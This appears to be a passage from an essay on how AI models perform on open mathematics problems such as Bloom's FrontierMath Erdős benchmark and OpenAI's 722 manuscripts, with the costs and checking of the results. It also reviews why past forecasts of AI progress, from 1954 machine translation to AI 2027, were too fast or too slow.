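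Systematic attempts have had low success rates. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1 to 2%. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for proofs in Lean, tried all 353 statements from Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by then. It resolved nine, or 2.5%.

Even that figure should be read with care, because some of the 353 statements are only parts or variants of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the nine settled statements came from seven problems, of which AlphaProof Nexus clearly solved four. Bloom's website also marks a fifth as solved, although the word "density" in the question has several possible meanings and one version is still open. The other two problems remain open, because the system settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other. The 353 statements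 were also a poor sample of difficult mathematics, because volunteers had not chosen them for their mathematical interest.

### How FrontierMath Erdős works

FrontierMath Erdős addresses most of Tao's objections by fixing the problems, the budget and the software in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, from about a tenth of the unsolved problems on his site. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then.

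A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, which ends when it succeeds, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it can use algebra software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement without adding assumptions, then runs the whole proof through Lean again.

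The checker can't verify that the Lean statement correctly expresses the original question. Volunteers had already written 50 of the 68 statements for a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

The conjectures aren't fully independent either. One famous problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number, so proving one disproves the other two. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom would be surprised if a single insight solved all seven, but it's possible. A sudden rise in the score could therefore come from one or two new ideas.

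### What GPT-6 Astra solved

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Later attempts suggest that Astra's lead of two solutions to none wasn't luck, although that result alone could easily have been. In total, Astra attempted those two problems ten times and solved them every time, for less than $300 per attempt. The four other models failed in all eight of their combined attempts at the same problems.

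The further attempts were less systematic and used larger budgets and different versions of the software around the model. They brought Astra's total to five problems, three of which concern graphs (sets of points with lines joining some of them).

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Can a graph that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
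| 126 | How few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | How small can n numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Must a graph with enough lines contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fraction from 1 up to 2 describe how fast some family of graphs can grow? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

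The most expensive of Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs contain three different arguments.

### What each solution cost

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions that count towards the score, or about $10,000 per solution. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, and more than 95% of the money went on attempts that failed. Those failures count towards the cost of a solution because nobody knew beforehand which attempts would succeed.

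All the attempts cost over $220,000. Subtracting the $20,000 for the first two solutions leaves over $200,000 for the three extra ones, or about $67,000 each. On this calculation, each extra solution cost nearly seven times as much as each of the first two.

OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran the benchmark, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved problem 1 during this run, for $405. Because that was over budget, Adamczewski and Bloom listed the solution with the extra ones and did not count it towards the score.

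| Way of counting | Benchmark run | Further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| With the $300 limit applied | $20,000 for 2 solutions, $10,000 each | over $200,000 for 3 more, about $67,000 each |
| By what was actually spent | about $37,000 for 3 solutions, $12,000 each | about $183,000 for 2 more, $92,000 each |

Either way, additional solutions cost about seven times as much as the first ones. This resembles a difficulty curve but measures it poorly, because the budgets, the software and the number of attempts all varied, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the increase. A controlled test would give every problem the same number of attempts at each of several budgets.

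The effect of a larger budget is hard to separate from luck. Astra failed to solve Problem 548 in the benchmark run after spending at least $545, then solved it in another attempt for $363. It didn't need a larger budget, and the second attempt may simply have been luckier. Solving Problem 571 cost $617, slightly more than any attempt in the benchmark run could spend, so the larger budget probably did help there.

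Most of the money went on problems that Astra never solved. It made 172 attempts at 56 of them, trying each two to five times. If its average success rate on those problems had been above about 1.7%, at least one attempt would very probably have succeeded. At 1.7%, a solution would take nearly 60 attempts and cost more than $30,000. Because the true rate was probably lower, solving one of these problems with Astra probably costs more than that on average.

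### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's list on the benchmark's web page. Astra had solved five of these but not the other 12. The list includes solutions from anyone, by any method and at any cost, so 17 out of 68 isn't a benchmark score. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI on a single day.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. They came from the unreleased model that had produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems (about 234) and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs.

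This time OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 are about 9% of the total, and the claimed full solutions about 6%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out.

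OpenAI has not published the list of 4,000 problems, so the 9% is hard to interpret. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has called for the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that some of the problems are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. If so, the success rate partly depends on which problems the model chose. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, and without both lists of problems nobody can tell why the two figures differ so much.

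### What the October results cost

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues guess this would cost $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so people probably gave the model little guidance after that.

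The three-hour average again covers only successful attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems took that long, the whole project took 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published result and 51 for each claimed full solution. At the prices Leech and colleagues guess, a full solution would cost between about $1,700 and $17,000. That range includes the $10,000 per solution in FrontierMath Erdős, but the two figures describe different sets of problems. The range would also be too low if failed attempts took longer than successful ones, which they may well have.

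An average can also hide a few results that took far more compute than the rest. The most striking claim in the release is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours. If the most important results took hundreds of times as much compute as the others, that would be strong evidence that difficulty rises steeply, but OpenAI has not published figures for individual problems.

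### How much of it has anyone checked?

About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. These are minimum figures, since nobody could carefully read 722 manuscripts in four days. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

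A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about the reasoning, but the formal statement it proves may still differ from the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. In FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, other people had settled the Lean statements before any model started work.

A team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

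The other case concerns Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that particle physics depends on. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that the theory exists, which is part of a problem with a $1 million prize. After the Lean code came out, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. A computer can confirm that such a proof is correct, but experts still have to decide whether it answers the original question.

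### Two other tests on research problems

First Proof tests AI on problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and that they have solved without publishing the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least a couple of the first round's ten problems had been open for years before their contributors solved them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten.

In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who wrote them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

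This 70% is far above Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, probably mostly because of the choice of problems. Mathematicians had already found a short proof for every First Proof problem. Nobody knew whether the 68 Erdős problems had short proofs, and many people had looked for them. The First Proof figure also counts a problem as solved if any of four systems solved it, and the systems could write proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean.

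For its FrontierMath Open Problems benchmark, Epoch AI chose 50 unsolved problems whose solution is an object that a computer can check. The July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge said he found using Claude Fable 5, is an object of this kind. Such a counterexample may be extremely hard to find, but checking it takes only algebra. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts the problems into four tiers by how notable a solution would be. The lowest tier is for moderately interesting problems that at least two independent teams must have worked on, and the next is for results that a strong researcher would be happy to produce regularly.

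Models don't need to write a Lean proof for this benchmark, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out other problems with its format. Most open questions require a general proof, so they don't fit the format. If the object a problem requires doesn't exist, no model can succeed, and Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10 to 40% of the problems. A model that solved 30% of the benchmark would therefore have solved between a third and a half of the problems that have a solution. The checking programs can also fail, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their checkers could not reliably identify a correct answer.

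### How formalisation lowers the scores

In FrontierMath Erdős, the $300 has to cover both finding a proof and writing it in Lean. Writing it in Lean can be much more work than finding it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Most of that length came from proving one deep result from first principles. The 18-page proof could cite the result, but the formal version had to prove it because Lean's mathematical library didn't contain it. A model could correctly solve an Erdős problem for $100 and still fail the benchmark because it needed another $10,000 to prove a result that any specialist would accept. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

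Nobody graded the informal arguments in Astra's failed attempts, so it isn't known how many were correct. Four of Astra's five solutions were probably among the easiest to formalise. The arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, the proof for problem 548 is surprisingly short, and the disproof of problem 1 uses linear algebra. Astra may be able to find only such arguments, or it may find others but be unable to formalise them within the budget.

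Forecasters who extrapolate the benchmark's scores should expect this burden to change over time. When someone adds a missing theorem to Lean's library, every later model with an up-to-date copy can use it without having to prove it. Scores could then rise even if the models got no better at mathematics. Scores would also rise if models got much better at writing Lean but not at mathematics.

The benchmark's format also gives no credit for some valuable results, such as showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem. Mathematicians often treat such a result as conclusive because it explains why nobody has found a proof of the conjecture.

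### Does a problem's reputation predict what it costs AI?

Astra solved two problems on every attempt, three more on some attempts, and the other 63 on none. This suggests that open problems have a long tail of difficulty and that AI has so far solved the easier ones. OpenAI's October results fit this interpretation, since a much stronger model produced publishable results on only about 9% of the problems it tried.

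But Astra's 172 failures don't show that the remaining problems were out of its reach. Astra solved five problems that have success rates of roughly one in three or better. If success rates are spread evenly over powers of ten, as on the log-linear curves for repeated attempts, there might be about five more problems with rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, another five between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on. With about three attempts at each, Astra would have had roughly an even chance of solving none of these additional problems. The failures are therefore consistent with a gradual decline in success rates as well as with a sudden drop.

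With such a tail, Astra would have needed around 250 times as many attempts to solve 12 more problems. Instead, other solvers, including a newer model, solved 12 more within two months. OpenAI's model may have used more compute than the benchmark allows, and it didn't have to produce its proofs in Lean. Even so, one model's difficulty curve is little help in predicting how long the problems will stay unsolved once the next model tries them.

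A problem's reputation among mathematicians may also be a poor guide to how much it costs to solve with AI. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It was probably his oldest open problem. Astra disproved it in half of its attempts, once for $405. Problem 548, from 1962, was well known as one of the most tantalising questions in its field, but Astra's proof was short and elegant.

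Successes on sets of problems that look harder support the same conclusion. Bloom tried to pick the hardest and most interesting of the open Erdős problems, yet solvers had dealt with 25% of his selection by the end of October. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release includes apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI ranked as most important. That is 18%, twice the rate for the 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed.

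These comparisons are weaker than they look. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, which raises the apparent success rate on important problems. The 25% combines the work of several solvers, while the 9% comes from one model. Erdős's questions come mostly from number theory and combinatorics, where a famous problem can have a short solution that everyone missed, so the results may not carry over to fields that need long chains of new theory.

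Difficulty judged after a problem is solved is a better predictor of Astra's results, though Astra solved only five problems. The two it always solved have elementary proofs. Problem 571 has the hardest proof of the five, in Bloom's opinion, and Astra solved it only once, for $617, more than twice the cost of any solution to the two easiest problems. This suggests that hard proofs do cost more to find with AI, but that people can't easily tell which problems have hard proofs until someone has solved them. Bloom warns that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to an existing method.

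So both readings can be right. The cost of solving open problems with a given model can vary by many orders of magnitude, and it is hard to tell from a problem's age and fame where it falls in that range. A forecaster might predict fairly well how many of Bloom's 68 problems AI will solve by some date, but have almost no idea whether a particular famous conjecture will be one of them.

To test this, experts would have to rank a set of problems by expected difficulty, and then the same model would have to attempt all of them at several budgets. Bloom chose his 68 problems for difficulty but did not rank them. Erdős offered prizes for some of them based on how hard or important he thought they were, but many have no prize, so the prizes give only a partial ranking. Epoch AI's tiers for FrontierMath Open Problems rate how notable a solution would be, and a notable result can be easy to prove.

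## When forecasts missed, was rising difficulty the reason?

Rising difficulty was the main reason for some of the best-known misses, including early forecasts for machine translation and self-driving cars. It explains fewer of the recent misses. Forecasts of AI scores in mathematics since 2021 have mostly been too low, often because forecasters expected the problems to stay too hard for AI for longer than they did.

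Forecasts of AI progress can miss for reasons other than rising difficulty. The scored task may leave out much of the real work. A technology that works may spread slowly because companies have to build factories, get permits and win customers. Forecasters may also misjudge how fast compute and methods will improve. Several of these causes can contribute to the same miss, so choosing the main one is partly a matter of judgement.

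### Machine translation and self-driving cars

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program used only 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the team had chosen the sentences to suit it. Extrapolating from this single demonstration, Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. Twelve years later, a committee advising the US government saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

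In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on translation himself, wrote that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few that remained were very hard. One of his examples was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen must be a child's playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but no dictionary or grammar contains that fact. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with naming the "first step fallacy", the mistake of assuming that an early success is part of the way to the goal. Dreyfus warns that carrying on from an early success doesn't guarantee reaching the goal.

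Bar-Hillel was right about the pace of progress but wrong about the limit. He thought fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, because a machine would need encyclopaedic knowledge of the world. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from text, and they now translate sentences like his example with little difficulty. The remaining problems were extremely hard for the methods of 1960, and a different method eventually solved them.

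Self-driving cars followed a similar course. In 2007, several finished the Urban Challenge, a race that the US defence research agency DARPA held in a mock town. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from 2023, points out that 16 years later such cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but still weren't ready for general use. The remaining work was handling rare situations, such as black ice, fire hoses and police officers directing traffic. Some were impossible to foresee, such as when people disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on them, or when one car drove into wet concrete.

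Developers discovered these situations gradually, because a car had to stay in its lane before it could get far enough to come across windblown rubbish, and had to handle rubbish before it could drive enough miles to come across many fire engines. Estimates of the remaining work therefore grew as the cars improved.

The early miles can make developers' experience seem more thorough than it is. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A car then meets an unusual situation every 1,000 miles on average. After a million miles, developers have seen about 1,000 unusual situations, but more than 90% of the kinds have never come up.

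In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He was counting cars that a software update was supposed to make driverless, so the forecast depended almost entirely on finishing the software. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that autonomous vehicles still provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024.

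The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, expects the share to reach 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, about doubling every year. The median AI expert predicted 7.3% for 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. Mayland attributes the difference to regulation and physical barriers, and compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. If he is right, a small share in 2027 won't show that driving is still unsolved. Companies may have working cars and still need years to build them and get each city's permission.

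### AI 2027 against the first year of its scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted specific values for benchmarks, revenue and other measures from 2025 onwards, partly by extrapolating METR's time horizon, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked the 2025 values in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A simple average of the predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, which had grown mostly on schedule.

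The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated the score. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Harder remaining problems could explain this. Epoch AI found that the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, leaving 13% that none of them had solved. But some of those may have been faulty. An OpenAI audit from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, found flawed tests in at least 59% of 138 problems that models often failed, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the benchmark. As with FrontierMath, some of the apparent difficulty may have come from errors in the benchmark.

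*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. It came out before METR released the results of its early-2025 experiment, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said it now thinks the speedup in late 2025 was about as large as it had originally estimated for early 2025. Much of the error therefore came from a wrong starting point. AI could do impressive things on coding tests, but the authors had overestimated how much it was already helping with real work.

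Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. For the forecast's most important measure, METR's 80% time horizon, the result depends on which of two curves counts as the forecast. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

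In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as a working figure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the new calculation left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. The higher estimate therefore doesn't show that AI sped up. The worst miss in the new calculation was on public concern about AI, which barely rose in the survey the authors had chosen.

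A scenario also differs slightly from a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail. The scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Their model gave December 2028 for a superhuman AI coder, but Lifland expected one in 2030 because he had allowed for unknown problems with the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

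### The forecasts for MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes using methods such as base rates, trend extrapolation and expert opinion. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their predictions with the results.

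| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

When the forecasts were made, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected just over 50% in 2025, but the score reached 50.3% three years earlier. Steinhardt had thought their MATH predictions were too optimistic, so it would be wrong to blame the miss on carelessness. Samotsvety, a specialist group he had paid about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score, gave about a 25% chance that it would be higher than 50.3%. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could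 do.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google announced on the forecasts' target date. The previous record was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high if the target date had been one day earlier.

This miss came mostly from a change in methods. The early scores also contained very little information. A commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that GPT-2 had scored below 15% in nearly every subject and at nearly every level of difficulty, which could mean that it was too weak at basic arithmetic to have a chance on most problems. If many problems require the same missing skill, a model that learns it can suddenly solve many of them. The problems would then be close together in difficulty, as Xu and Shulman expected of tasks in general, even though a score of 6.9% made them all seem far beyond the model's ability.

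Forecasters did better the following year. In June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the median forecast Steinhardt had registered in advance (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). He had listed possible improvements and estimated how much each would add. Most of them happened, but he forgot that larger models usually get more training data too. This method deals with difficulty indirectly, because the forecaster considers what the next system will have that the last one lacked.

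Adversarial CIFAR-10 is an exception. The same forecasters used the same methods over the same period but expected too much progress on it, so they weren't simply pessimistic about AI.

### The Olympiad and FrontierMath

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%.

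An event with a 2.3% probability can happen even if nobody made a mistake. Four such surprises are stronger evidence of a mistake, but they aren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models caused all of them.

On climate technology, by contrast, the participants were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the total was 0.01 million. Experts were even more optimistic. Both technologies need large plants and willing buyers, so these misses are more like Musk's robotaxi forecasts than the MATH forecasts. Across the tournament's questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

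Like the tournament's participants, mathematicians such as Terence Tao and Igor Pak were too cautious. In 2024, they expected AI to take years or even decades to solve some FrontierMath problems, but Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026. Tao and Pak were judging how hard the mathematics was for people, and neither gave a probability for a particular score. Epoch AI projected 70% for the first half of 2026, which was also too low on the corrected problems, but by much less.

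The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. They had a large advantage over the mathematicians, because they were looking only a year ahead and OpenAI had already reported 24% for o3. Their accuracy still suggests that recent scores were a better guide to the next year's results than expert judgements of difficulty.

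Some forecasts have underestimated progress by measuring it on a task that was too easy. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the economy, and assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. In a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the true figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to about a fourfold improvement, and 200% to about 240-fold. Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an older image-recognition system. Researchers had already made its task much more efficient, and harder tasks had far more room for improvement. Progress on the easy task therefore understated progress on harder ones, the reverse of what critics usually warn about.

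### The expert panel and its 15 coding problems

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The *LiveCodeBench Pro* paper had reported that the best model, without external tools, solved 0% of the hard problems on its first attempt.

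The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though experts had expected that to take five years.

The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment, this set had only 15, so the 33% result is five problems and the experts' 14% forecast is about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved just two that none of them had. As on FrontierMath, part of the gain may have come from more reliably solving problems that some earlier model could already solve.

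The rules of the question also favoured a high result, because they count the highest score at any time in the year, which will usually be above the average or final score. New problems replace old ones on the benchmark, and a later set might be harder, but the institute says the answer can't now fall below 33%.

### Did forecasters consider difficulty at all?

Some forecasters accounted for rising difficulty, but usually without quantifying it. A few dozen participants in the 2025 survey explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI compared their reasons with the results.

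| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The worst underestimate was for Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Some forecasters expected it to be quite hard and did not extend the existing trend, though it is unclear how they chose a particular score. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high, some argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, but they did not consider the problems that would remain unsolved near the top.

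An older mistake was to judge difficulty by the methods then in use. Erdil cites a well-known 2013 paper in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write down what to do in every situation. That was reasonable for the software of the time. Deep learning then produced systems that write and translate without anyone specifying the procedure.

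Mayland considered several factors besides rising difficulty when he made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. He thought about how much deep thought they require, and warned himself that what is hard for people may be easy for machines. But the largest influence on his forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland gave AI a 40% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the problems by 2030, while the experts' median was about 20%. For 2040, he gave 80% and the experts' median was 60% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

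He gave only 2% for 2027 because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is correct, this question will almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027. Because the prize rules would explain that result, it should not count as a success for sceptical forecasters.

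Most benchmark questions also don't account for the resources a system uses. Steinhardt asked for the highest credible score by any system, with no limit on compute, so a company could reach the predicted score by using a thousand times as much. The answers therefore can't show whether the required resources were rising steeply. His MATH question did exclude calculators, which mattered because GPT-4 with a code interpreter reached 84.3% soon after the 2023 deadline.

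The panel's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an exception. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI partly by price, requiring a system to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. To answer the question properly, forecasters have to consider how difficulty rises.

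### Forecasts due by the end of 2026

Most of the forecasts for 2026 that can already be checked were too cautious. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro passed the panel's median forecast before the year began. GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September, which traders had thought very unlikely in May.

In the spring the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In November METR's updated estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, and Astra's 80% horizon is 10% to 23% as long, as with other recent models, the 80% horizon would be four to nine hours. The median expert had expected eight hours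 in 2030.

Cotra, who now works at METR, also found that her own forecasts were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, or about half a working week, by the end of 2026.

Her forecasts of specific tasks had more mixed results. In January she named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked them on 13 August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It had probably also made a simple visual novel. AI had arguably done one of the harder tasks, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but people doubted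 that it could write the paper alone. AI was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than she predicted. But she gave five milestones an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implies about five successes by the end of the year. There were three or four by mid-August, close to what a well-calibrated forecaster would expect. The differences between fields matter more than the total, since progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations while logistics was roughly on track. She adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

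Progress is behind some of the more ambitious forecasts. At the pace of *AI 2027*, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Even METR's November estimate for Astra is a third of that. The scenario also predicted that AI would be speeding up AI software research by a factor of 1.9 by then, and its authors reported in August that this measure was still well behind. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, which predicted $55 billion a year for the leading company. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

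Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) left open another forecast, that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, because nobody had shown AI doing such research from start to finish without help.

### Sorting the misses by cause

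| Forecast | Error | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954 | Too fast | Harder remaining problems |
| Robotaxis, 2019 | Too fast | Harder remaining problems, later slow deployment |
| *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified | Too fast | Harder remaining problems or faulty tests |
| *AI 2027* on AI's help with research | Too fast | Gap between scored tasks and real work |
| MATH in 2022 | Too slow | Misjudged methods |
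| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Too slow | Misjudged methods |
| Mathematicians on FrontierMath | Too slow | Misjudged methods and compute |
| LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Too slow | Misjudged methods |
| Algorithmic progress, 2020 | Too slow | Misjudged methods |

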